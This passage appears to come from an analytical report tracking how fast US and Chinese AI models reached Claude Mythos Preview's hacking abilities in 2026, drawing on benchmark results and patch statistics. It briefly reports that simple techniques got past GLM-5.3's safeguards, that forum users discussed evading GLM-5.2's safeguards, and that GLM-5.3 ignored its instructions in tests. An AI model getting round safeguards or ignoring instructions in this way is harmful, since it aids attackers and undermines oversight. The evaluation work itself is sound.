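Critics usually charge that frightening claims help Anthropic raise money and win rules that suit it. In a September 2026 broadcast on the public television station TPT, the journalist Amrith Ramkumar said that Sacks calls this regulatory capture. Ramkumar offered the counterexample of someone who had left the company and so had nothing obvious to gain from the regulations. That person's case doesn't answer the charge against people who still work there.

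Anthropic certainly had money at stake. Its revenue was running at $9 billion a year in December 2025 and nearly $20 billion by March 2026, according to Derek Thompson's *Anthropic Thinks AI Might Destroy the Economy. It’s Building It Anyway* (2026). By October the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Associated Press' *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026) reports that the company told investors its models might develop too quickly for adequate safety measures. Anthropic also presented the share sale as a step towards reducing the dangers of AI, which made the warning part of its sales pitch.

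The figures can also be read as evidence against a commercial motive. Anthropic's revenue had doubled before outsiders had heard much about Mythos, so the company hardly needed a scare to find customers. It also gave up the chance to sell its best model to everyone, though it is hard to judge from outside how much of a sacrifice that was, since the model was expensive to run and the publicity was enormous.

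According to an unofficial copy of a BBC report, *We need to stop AI developing without humans, says Anthropic co-founder*, Clark denied that Anthropic tries to impress paying customers by talking about the growing power of AI. He said he wanted to "tell the world what we're seeing inside these companies". He may well mean it, but he also had a large financial interest.

Critics also remembered GPT-2. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of that model, which wrote fairly convincing prose, for fear that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. Clark was then OpenAI's policy director. The company released the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Many people came to regard the episode as a false alarm, so it was natural to wonder in April 2026 whether Clark's new warning was another.

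Outsiders can check the 2026 warning more easily than the one in 2019. Nobody could say then how much harm a machine that wrote fake news would do, but developers can look at their code and see whether a reported flaw is there. Anthropic also published cryptographic fingerprints of reports it was still keeping secret, and the company will be embarrassed if the flaws in them turn out to be trivial.

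The critics also had interests at stake. AISLE sells a competing product and benefits if customers believe that the model is not what matters. Its study gained much of its influence through Bruce Schneier, a well-known security writer who is also an adviser to AISLE, according to the LessWrong essay. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* says that AISLE replicated many of Anthropic's examples with smaller, cheaper models, but that passage doesn't mention how much help the models had. Semgrep and Vidoc also sell security services. Almost everyone who knew enough to test the model had a stake in the results, which makes AISI's findings especially valuable.

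Some of the exaggeration came from people repeating Anthropic's claims. In a video explainer in April, Wiblin called Mythos "an AI that can break into almost any computer on Earth". He later withdrew the line. Anthropic had not shown that the model could break into fully updated versions of all the main operating systems, and only the best state hackers are known to have ever broken into iPhones remotely. He still thought AI had become a very big deal for security.

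Many security professionals felt that governments had overreacted. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) quotes Isaac Evans, Semgrep's chief executive, who called the model "a real technical advance" but thought the response went beyond what anyone knew about its effects in the field. A researcher with early access said AI had been finding more bugs than people could deal with "for months if not years", and that the hard part was checking and fixing them. The researcher acknowledged that Mythos Preview needed less careful instructions than older models, so people with less skill could use it.

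By August the warning no longer came from Anthropic alone. CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* reported that an open letter with more than 100 signatories, including OpenAI, said hospitals, technology firms and other companies could soon face attacks using AI. OpenAI's signature makes it harder to dismiss the warning as one company's advertising, but it does little to answer the charge of self-interest, because OpenAI was selling cybersecurity models too.

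The following month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went much further than Clark had in April. He warned that in six months to a year an AI might direct a swarm of agents capable of seizing the whole internet, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Give Safety Measures* (2026). The published tests of Mythos Preview do not come close to supporting that, since the networks it took over were small and undefended. But Amodei was talking about future systems, and the period he gave does not begin until March 2027.

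## Did other companies match the model within months?

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, came close in 17 days. On 30 April 2026, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had done about as well as Mythos Preview in its hacking tests. Other results showed that Mythos Preview was still well ahead at building exploits, but by late June OpenAI had a model that roughly matched it on a leading exploit-building test. Both dates fall within Clark's "few months".

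Anthropic had expected a longer lead. When it announced Mythos Preview, it estimated that another company would need 6 to 18 months to release a model with similar abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). That meant October 2026 at the earliest. Six days after the announcement, Clark gave a shorter estimate, which was more accurate.

OpenAI can hardly have built GPT-5.5 in response to Mythos Preview, because three weeks is far too short to train and test such a model. The two companies seem to have developed similar hacking abilities separately and at nearly the same time, as one would expect if hacking skill comes with general progress. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI also saw the new abilities as a by-product of gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding.

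### A tie in AISI's tests

On AISI's expert puzzles, GPT-5.5 had an average success rate of 71.4 per cent, plus or minus 8.0 points, and Mythos Preview had 68.6 per cent, plus or minus 8.7 points. Both scored far higher than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.4 (52.4 per cent), and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 (48.6 per cent).

The two leading models are 2.8 points apart. If their errors are independent, the margin of error on that gap is about 12 points (the square root of 8.0² + 8.7²), so the test can't show which model is better. AISI's earlier figure for Mythos Preview was 73 per cent, which would have put it first.

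The results on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network, also don't show that either model is better. GPT-5.5 took over the whole network in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 3 of 10. If both models had a one-in-four chance of succeeding on each attempt, their totals would still differ by at least one about four times in five.

None of this proves that the models were equal. Ten attempts are too few to reveal anything but a very large difference.

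### Where Mythos Preview was still ahead

The picture changed in May, when AISI published results for the newer version of Mythos Preview and academic researchers released harder tests of exploit-building.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's expert puzzles, April report | 71.4% (±8.0) | 68.6% (±8.7) |
| "The Last Ones", April report | 2 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| "The Last Ones", May report | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10, newer version |
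| "Cooling Tower", May report | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10, newer version |
| ExploitGym, flaws exploited out of 898 | 120 | 157 |
| ExploitBench, full control out of 41 | 2 | 21 |

A gap of 6 to 3 on "The Last Ones" is weak evidence by itself, since two equally good models would differ by at least that much about one time in four. But the same model also did better on the industrial range, and its lead on ExploitBench is too large to attribute to chance.

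*ExploitGym*, the paper that introduced that benchmark, reports that Mythos Preview exploited about 30 per cent more flaws than GPT-5.5. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview gained full control ten times as often as GPT-5.5. The most likely reason for the difference is that ExploitBench leaves more of the software's defences on. Bugcrowd, whose staff helped build ExploitBench, says GPT-5.5 got past the sandbox in about half of the cases but gained full control in only two. GPT-5.5 was still the best model the public could use.

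Epoch AI says many people thought Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equally capable partly because some comparisons used the early version of Mythos Preview, which was very close to GPT-5.5 but much weaker than the April version.

The other reason is that many of the tests were too easy. If two students score 98 and 99 in an exam, the exam can't show how far apart they are. The highest possible score can also be below 100 per cent, because some questions are faulty. Epoch estimates that about 5 per cent of the software flaws in the CyberGym test come with descriptions too vague to work from, so a perfect model would score about 95 per cent.

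On Epoch's combined index, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead of the earlier trend, while Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead. The two ranges overlap (GPT-5.5's is 1 to 5 months), but by the central estimates GPT-5.5 was three or four months of ordinary progress behind Mythos Preview.

Whether GPT-5.5 fulfilled Clark's forecast depends on what he meant by "just like this". It did if a rival only had to reach a similar level in AISI's April tests, but not if it also had to match the model Anthropic had just announced at building exploits. The stricter standard is probably fairer, because that skill was Anthropic's main reason for holding the model back. By that standard, the forecast had not been met by May, but most of its time remained.

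### Anyone could buy GPT-5.5

When AISI published its results, OpenAI was already selling GPT-5.5 to the public, both in ChatGPT and as a model programmers could build into their own software. Anthropic was still limiting Mythos Preview to selected organisations. Schneier (2026) noted the same difference in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*. His title slightly overstates the evidence, since AISI's tests mostly measure attacks on systems with known weaknesses, not the search for new flaws in real software.

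This went further than Clark's forecast. In May, a thief targeting the shoe shop could not get Mythos Preview, but could open an OpenAI account and use the company's public model. The obstacle was that model's safeguards.

OpenAI also gave vetted defenders less restricted versions of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 through a programme called Trusted Access. These versions would help with security work that the public versions might refuse. Axios reported that OpenAI was helping federal agencies, state and local governments and foreign allies to sign up. The main difference from Anthropic was that OpenAI also let the public use the underlying models.

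GPT-5.5 was clearly worse than Mythos Preview at building exploits, and the public could use it only with safeguards on. This weakens the argument, made by some sceptics, that the fuss about Mythos Preview was overdone because GPT-5.5 was just as good and its release had caused no disaster.

### How fast the abilities were growing

AISI's estimates of the pace help explain why a lead would be short. Its estimate of the doubling time for the length of hacking tasks fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026. That raises the implied growth over a year from a little less than threefold to almost sixfold.

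At the faster rate, a company three or four months behind would have a model that could handle tasks about 60 per cent as long as the leader's. That is a real disadvantage, but the company's next model could remove it.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. AISI had estimated that an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, could reliably complete tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. On every attempt, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more. It also solved the sixth every time once AISI lifted its limit on how much text the model could process. AISI describes the two models' results as some of the largest jumps it has seen in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

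AISI fitted the trend to a few models, though leaving out any one of them kept the February estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Results from the research non-profit METR, which measures the same thing for software engineering, implied a doubling time of 4.2 months. AISI could not tell whether the two April models were a one-off or the start of a faster trend, and it warns against treating the curve as a prediction.

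### OpenAI's models from June to December

On 26 June OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes the model as competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, the test on which GPT-5.5 had done badly. Sol needed about a third as much output text as Mythos Preview. At the two companies' list prices, that text would cost about a twelfth as much.

This was ten and a half weeks after Clark's talk, and it is the best date for when his forecast came true by the stricter standard. OpenAI ran the test itself, but a later government comparison fits its result. The British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that the leading US models gained full control in 20 of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Mythos Preview had done so in 21.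 The figure of 20 covers the leading US models as a group, so it doesn't isolate OpenAI's.

Sol found bugs in Firefox and in Chromium, the software Google's Chrome is based on, and produced some of the building blocks of an exploit. But it did not build a complete working attack on either browser by itself. OpenAI thought the model was better at helping people find and fix flaws than at reliably carrying out whole attacks. At the US government's request, the company first gave the model to a small group of partners. It planned a wider release within weeks.

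OpenAI's next model went well past the level Clark had described. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in a forthcoming model called Astra. A model reaches the critical threshold in OpenAI's safety rules if it can find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-protected, important systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

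By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a score of 100 per cent on ExploitBench. OpenAI was wary of that score because Astra might have seen the answers in its training data, so it also tested the model on 20 serious flaws in the same part of Chrome that had become public more recently. Astra gained full control far more often than Sol, and found and used two zero-days in the process. In expert-led assessments, it also built an attack that could run commands on a computer whose browser opened a malicious file.

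Two days later OpenAI released the model to the public as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. At first OpenAI kept the most advanced hacking abilities for a small group of testers, and it planned to extend them to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. In November it added GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model for trusted defenders, which Riley's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (2026) describes as a version of Astra. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the model is trained to find flaws, confirm that someone could exploit them and help fix them, within the limits that researchers set.

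By then each of the two companies sold a heavily safeguarded model to everyone and offered a more permissive one to organisations it had approved.

AISI published its latest results on 1 December. Its new range, Zero Energy, imitates a company network with stronger security than "The Last Ones". The older range had a planted route for the model to find, but Zero Energy had none. Its designers had also reviewed it for weaknesses, so a model had to find a way in that they didn't know about.

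GPT-6.2 Astra, an updated version from November, took over the network in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault stopped its twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. OpenAI released Astra about ten weeks after announcing Sol.

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). A full-length run on the older, easier range had cost roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, which never finished that range.

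Zero Energy still had no security team watching for intruders, and a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start. AISI also tested the models with their cyber safeguards off, so an ordinary customer could not expect the same results. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre nevertheless responded that organisations must reassess their resilience.

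### Google and Meta

Clark spoke of "other companies", but there is much less evidence that a second rival matched the model. In Bugcrowd's account of the spring ExploitBench results, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's public models made some progress inside the browser's sandbox, but Gemini was behind GPT-5.5 and far behind Mythos Preview.

The security company Irregular's CyScenarioBench tests whether a model can complete an attack from start to finish. Mythos Preview succeeded in 29.2 per cent of runs, and its successor Mythos 5 in 36.7 per cent. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark both scored zero. Epoch AI confirmed with Irregular that scores from different companies were comparable. But it collected the scores in June, when Gemini 3 Pro was already an old model, so they don't establish what Google or Meta had achieved by the end of the year.

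Zero Energy can't settle the question so far either. All three models in the December results were OpenAI's, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says only that the institute expects to test other developers' models in future. The results include no Anthropic models, so nobody outside the companies can yet say whether Mythos Preview would have broken in.

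## How soon did freely downloadable Chinese models catch up?

Chinese open-weight models caught up much sooner than Clark expected. In April he thought that Chinese models with Mythos Preview's abilities that anyone could download were at least a year away. By September, a Chinese open-weight model had nearly matched Mythos Preview at building exploits, in a test that Anthropic ran itself. In November the Chinese company Moonshot AI released another, and AISI found it about as good as Mythos Preview's successor at attacking simulated networks.

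It is less certain that any single Chinese model can do everything Mythos Preview could do in April. The results come from different tests, and some come from companies with something to gain.

### Before Clark's talk

The Chinese models started well behind. Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, five months before Clark spoke, and CAISI judged it the most capable Chinese model yet. But it was only a modest improvement on an earlier model from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, and hacking was one of the areas where it had improved least. Judging by that model, it was reasonable to guess that catching up would take a year or more.

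By the spring there were signs of faster progress. The essay *chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled* describes a private test of GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai (Zhipu AI in China). The testers used ten scenarios based on vulnerabilities they had found themselves, including one that allowed account takeovers at a major American bank. GLM-5.1 did better than Claude Opus 4.6, which was then only a few months old. Critics alleged that Z.ai had "distilled" GLM-5.1 from Opus 4.6, meaning that it had trained GLM-5.1 on Opus 4.6's answers. The test was small, and Opus 4.6 was far behind Mythos Preview at building exploits.

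### GLM-5.2 and a gap of four to seven months

Z.ai released its next model, GLM-5.2, on 16 June. The software company Graphistry said GLM-5.2 was the first open-weight model it would recommend for "frontier-like" security work, according to *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (Axios, 2026). A security consultant told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums were already discussing how easily they could get around the model's safeguards.

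In July, AISI measured how many months open-weight models lagged behind leading closed ones. For each open-weight model, it looked for a leading closed model with about the same results and counted the months between the two releases. It used 70 short tasks, each testing a particular skill, and gave every model five attempts at each task.

On these tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both about four months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. CAISI (2026) also found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, from February, in hacking, but matched GPT-5.2, from December 2025, in overall ability. GLM-5.2 therefore trailed the American models by about two months less in hacking than in overall ability, whereas hacking had been a weak point of Kimi K2 Thinking.

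The Chinese models did worse at whole attacks. On "The Last Ones", AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network, GLM-5.2 did as well as Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Overall it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and was not among the best hacking models even when new. AISI could not tell whether the models lacked the skill for a particular step or the ability to keep a long attack going. It also gave these results less weight because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks.

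Together these comparisons gave a gap of 4 to 7 months. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The true gap in July may have been slightly smaller, because AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models.

The Chinese models were also cheaper. A full-length run on a range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro's low cost is less impressive because it did not get very far. A fairer comparison covers only the tasks that both models in a pair always solved. In the first pair, those tasks cost $15.17 each with Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2. In the second, they cost $12.50 each with Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with V4-Pro.

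If the gap stayed the same, an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, though AISI warned against using its figure to make such forecasts. AISI had measured how long Chinese developers took to reach the level of February's models, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made an unusually large jump since then. Nobody knew yet whether Chinese developers could make the same jump as quickly.

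Clark discussed the findings on 20 July in *Import AI 465*, an issue of his newsletter (Clark, 2026). He accepted that the gap was shrinking, though he did not mention his April forecast. He thought that open-weight models could look strong on tests and still lack some of the general ability of the best closed models. He wrote that people in the industry call this missing quality "big model smell".

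### Kimi K3 fell short in July

Moonshot released Kimi K3 four days before Clark's newsletter and planned to publish its 2.8 trillion parameters by 27 July. In Moonshot's own tests, the model usually matched Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol or came just behind them. Clark suspected "benchmaxxing", or tuning a model to do well on popular tests at the expense of its wider ability.

His suspicion soon looked justified, at least for hacking. The British and American institutes tested the model together and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent on ExploitBench, the exploit-building test. The leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026).

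Kimi K3's entire score came from partial credit for progress towards an exploit. It gained full control on none of the 41 tasks, while the best American models did so on an average of 20, about as many as Mythos Preview did in the spring.

Kimi K3 did better on "The Last Ones", where it reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Its average was close to the 16 steps AISI reported for Opus 4.6 in April, so on this range Kimi K3 was roughly where Anthropic's public model had been five months earlier.

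Kimi K3 also took over the whole network in one of its ten attempts, which Opus 4.6 had never done, though one success is weak evidence of a reliable ability. The two best closed models available to the public took it over in six and seven of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone had given it initial access. AISI had reached a similar conclusion about Mythos Preview in April.

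The gap was smaller for criminals than these scores suggest. The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities, but a criminal with an ordinary account can't switch them off. Kimi K3's safeguards were on, and they did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks.

The security company Irregular ran its own copy of Kimi K3 and tested it on CyScenarioBench, the company's test of multi-stage attacks. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to solve any of them. GLM-5.2 had often completed an early stage but never a whole attack. At the end of 2025, every publicly tested model, including closed ones, had scored zero. Closed models first succeeded in early 2026.

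Irregular also asked Kimi K3 to look for new vulnerabilities in real systems. The model made some progress but produced no confirmed result. Irregular thought that Kimi K3 knew enough about security, and that its main weakness was a lack of reliability during long attacks with many setbacks.

### Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws

In mid-August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. The company had trained it specifically to get better at finding vulnerabilities, by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Anthropic says it did not specifically train Mythos Preview to find vulnerabilities.

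This may be one reason why Clark's estimate was too long, because a company that trains for hacking directly can catch up faster there than elsewhere. Clark had argued that hacking skill comes with general progress, which would put a company that is a year behind in general about a year behind in hacking. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* describes the new abilities as "emergent", which suggests that they surprised Z.ai a little. Z.ai could still have trained for hacking directly if the practice worked better than it had expected.

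Z.ai held the parameters back for two weeks to finish its safety tests and strengthen the safeguards. It gave selected partners early access and reserved the most sensitive functions for verified users. The journalists Baptista and Chen noticed that its announcement used language similar to that of Project Glasswing. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, told them he knew of no Chinese developer that had publicly given safety as a reason for such a delay before.

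According to Z.ai's own figures, GLM-5.3 had caught up at reproducing known flaws. It scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, which tests this skill. Claude Mythos 5, which had replaced Mythos Preview in June, scored 83.8 per cent, little more than Mythos Preview in April. These differences are small enough to count as a tie. But Z.ai's ExploitBench figures show that GLM-5.3 had not caught up at building exploits.

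| Model | Released | ExploitBench score | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | June | 24% | AISI and CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | July | 32.2% | AISI and CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | August | 54.4% | Z.ai |
| Leading US models, average | By July | 76.2% | AISI and CAISI |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June | 78.0% | Z.ai |

Z.ai may have set up the test differently from the two institutes, so the scores are only roughly comparable. Still, GLM-5.3's score was more than double GLM-5.2's. Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own evaluation on 30 October, and it also rated GLM-5.3's ability to develop exploits at over twice its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

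Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 exploited 130 flaws in a six-hour version of the ExploitGym test, while Mythos 5 exploited 247. In the spring, Mythos Preview had exploited 157 with two hours for each flaw. So according to its own developer, GLM-5.3 was still somewhat behind the April model even with three times as long.

### Anthropic says the models "have now arrived"

Z.ai published GLM-5.3's parameters around the end of August. CAISI tested the model and on 17 September called it the most capable open-weight model for hacking. Twelve days later Anthropic published its own analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, in which Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote that models with abilities like those of Mythos Preview "have now arrived".

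Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, gives the figures from Anthropic's comparison. GLM-5.3 built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2 per cent) and Mythos Preview in 56 (13.7 per cent). If the attempts were independent, the margin of error on the difference would be nearly 5 percentage points, so the test can't show that Mythos Preview was better. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests*, described the result more cautiously than Anthropic did with "have now arrived". Given Z.ai's lower figures, "nears" seems about right.

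Anthropic is not a neutral judge of GLM-5.3. Z.ai gives the model away in competition with Anthropic's products, and a finding that it is dangerous could put customers off and encourage governments to restrict it. The finding also made Anthropic's April warning look correct. But no company likes to announce that a free model can do what its own restricted model did five months earlier. Neither CAISI nor the Japanese institute sells a model, and their results support the claim that GLM-5.3 was a big advance for open-weight models, though not the exact comparison with Mythos Preview.

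Fasano and colleagues also tested the safeguards that Z.ai had spent two extra weeks on. Simple techniques got past them between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, but never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. The comparison favours Anthropic, but the weakness in Z.ai's safeguards matters mostly for people with little skill. Others can get around the safeguards on a private copy anyway, as CAISI had pointed out in its assessment of GLM-5.2.

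Irregular's results came out at the end of October. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. It was still behind the leading closed models. In separate tests, it repeatedly ignored its instructions.

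GLM-5.3 was probably behind Mythos Preview as well at carrying out complete attacks, although it was close at building exploits. In Irregular's earlier tests, Mythos Preview succeeded in 29.2 per cent of its runs on CyScenarioBench. GLM-5.3 never solved 10 of the 13 scenarios, so even if it solved the other three every time, it would have succeeded in at most 3 out of 13 runs on average, or 23 per cent. This comparison assumes that Irregular used the same scenarios for both models.

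### Moonshot takes hacking data out of Kimi K3.1 Pro

On 23 October, Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has the same underlying model as Kimi K3. In its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the company says it spent much more computing power on the later stages of training, when a model practises tasks and learns from the results.

Moonshot said it had deliberately made this version worse at attacking computers, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reported that the company removed hacking data before releasing the parameters. Z.ai had done roughly the opposite two months earlier. Removing data is one of the few precautions that can still work after release, because users can easily train a model to stop refusing requests, but they need to find suitable material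 to teach it something it never learned.

The effect seems to have been modest. Moonshot's evidence is a test of its own, on which the figures were 81.0 per cent against 90.5. The test is unpublished, so outsiders can't check what it contained.

Moonshot published the parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026) compared the two models on three new ranges with stronger security than the older ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to reach Mythos 5's level. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range.

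Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in October, about four months after Mythos 5, and anyone could download its parameters in November, about five months after Mythos 5. Both gaps are within the 4 to 7 months that AISI had estimated in July, and AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held". In July it had been unclear whether Chinese developers could repeat the jump that the American models made in the spring. Moonshot had now done so, at least on these ranges.

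Kimi K3.1 Pro reached this level even though Moonshot had removed hacking data. Perhaps the company didn't remove much, but the result also fits Clark's view that hacking skill comes with general progress. According to Moonshot AI, the new model scored 65.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests how well models complete tasks on a computer by typing commands. GPT-6 Astra scored 58.2 per cent and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4 per cent. Attacking a network involves a lot of the same command-line work. To find out how much the removal achieved, someone would have to test a version trained on the full data on the same ranges.

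### What the ranges leave out

The ranges don't show whether Kimi K3.1 Pro equals either Mythos model at building exploits. A model can take over a network by finding passwords, misusing accounts and exploiting weaknesses that others have already explained, which is very different from turning a new browser flaw into a working exploit, as Mythos Preview did. In July, Kimi K3 failed to gain full control on any of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, and Kimi K3.1 Pro is the same model with more training. The extra training may have fixed that weakness, or the missing hacking data may have left it in place.

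The ranges also don't measure how well a model finds zero-days in real software, the other half of Anthropic's April announcement. "Comparable" results on three ranges could also hide a real difference between the models, as they did in the spring, when AISI's first results made GPT-5.5 look equal to Mythos Preview.

AISI made the comparison with Mythos 5, while Clark was talking about Mythos Preview. This difference should not matter much, because Mythos 5 is newer and did slightly better in Irregular's tests of complete attacks. A model that matches it has probably passed the April standard for such attacks.

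The best closed models had improved in the meantime. OpenAI's two Astra models beat Zero Energy, which Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, describes as the most difficult range AISI had built. This is presumably the range that Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mythos 5 failed to complete. But Clark's forecast was about the level of April 2026, so the newer American models don't count against it.

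### How early were they?

Z.ai published GLM-5.3's parameters about four and a half months after Clark's talk, and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's after a little under seven. Clark had said that freely downloadable Chinese models would catch up in a year to a year and a half. If he was counting from the day of the talk, that meant April 2027 at the earliest, and even Kimi K3.1 Pro came out about five months before then.

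If Clark was counting from the release of the rivals' models, as the direct quotations suggest, his error was larger. He had allowed at least twelve months, but GLM-5.3 came out about two months after OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Kimi K3.1 Pro came out a little over four months after it.

Clark's estimate was long even compared with the 2025 gap of 6 to 10 months. Adding that gap to the date of Mythos Preview's announcement gives a range of October 2026 to February 2027. AISI did not publish its estimate of the gap until July, so Clark may not have known it. He may also have expected Mythos Preview's advance to be unusually hard to copy, a possibility that AISI took seriously.

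The evidence that Chinese models have caught up is split between two models. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits but probably not at complete attacks, while Kimi K3.1 Pro has matched a Mythos model only at attacks on simulated networks. If Clark meant a single Chinese model with all of these abilities, tests have not yet shown that one exists, and his original timetable could still turn out to be right. The distinction makes little difference to potential victims, because an attacker can download both models.

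## Could software be repaired fast enough?

In 2026 AI models found flaws much faster than people repaired them. Some large companies fixed their own software quickly, but open-source projects, many of which rely on volunteers, fell behind. By 2 November Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of them.

By then anyone could download a Chinese model that was good at building exploits, so no AI company could protect the shoe shop by closing a thief's account. The shop depended on other people to repair its software and on the shopkeeper to install the repairs.

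### From a flaw to a fix

Suppose a model flags a possible flaw in the free program that runs the shop's order page. Someone first has to confirm that it is real. Anthropic has hired six security firms to do most of this work for the flaws its models find. A reviewer reproduces the problem, rates its severity, checks whether a fix already exists and writes a report for the program's maintainers, the people who look after its code.

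The maintainers then have to write a patch that removes the flaw without breaking anything else, and release it in a new version. The shop stays exposed until the shopkeeper, or the company that hosts the website, installs that version. If a model speeds up only the search for flaws, they pile up at the next step.

The finder normally keeps the flaw secret while the maintainers fix it. By convention, the finder publishes it after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch comes out if the maintainers finish early. The deadline gives maintainers a reason to hurry, and the wait after a patch gives users time to install it. If attackers are already using the flaw, Anthropic aims to publish within seven days.

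This arrangement works well only if nobody else finds the flaw in the meantime. Anyone who does has a zero-day, and the shopkeeper doesn't know the order page is unsafe. Releasing a patch also shows attackers where the flaw was. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* says AI models are very good at working backwards from a patch to an exploit, so users have less and less time to update.

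### Anthropic's count in May

Anthropic published its first detailed figures on 22 May, 45 days after it launched Project Glasswing. Mythos Preview had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and flagged 23,019 possible flaws. The model rated 6,202 of them high or critical, the two most serious levels.

Reviewers had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They found that 1,587 (90.6 per cent) were real and that 1,094 (62.4 per cent) were both real and serious. More than a third of those checked were therefore either less severe than the model had rated them or not flaws at all. In April, contractors had agreed with the model's exact rating 89 per cent of the time, but on a much smaller, hand-picked sample. Anthropic calculated that if the unchecked flaws were like the checked ones, the scans had already found nearly 3,900 serious flaws.

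Anthropic also said that it had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, and that 75 of these now had patches.

Maintainers had fixed 75 of 530 reported flaws, or 14 per cent. This is a fairer figure than 75 out of 23,019, or 0.3 per cent, because nobody had told them about most of the 23,019.

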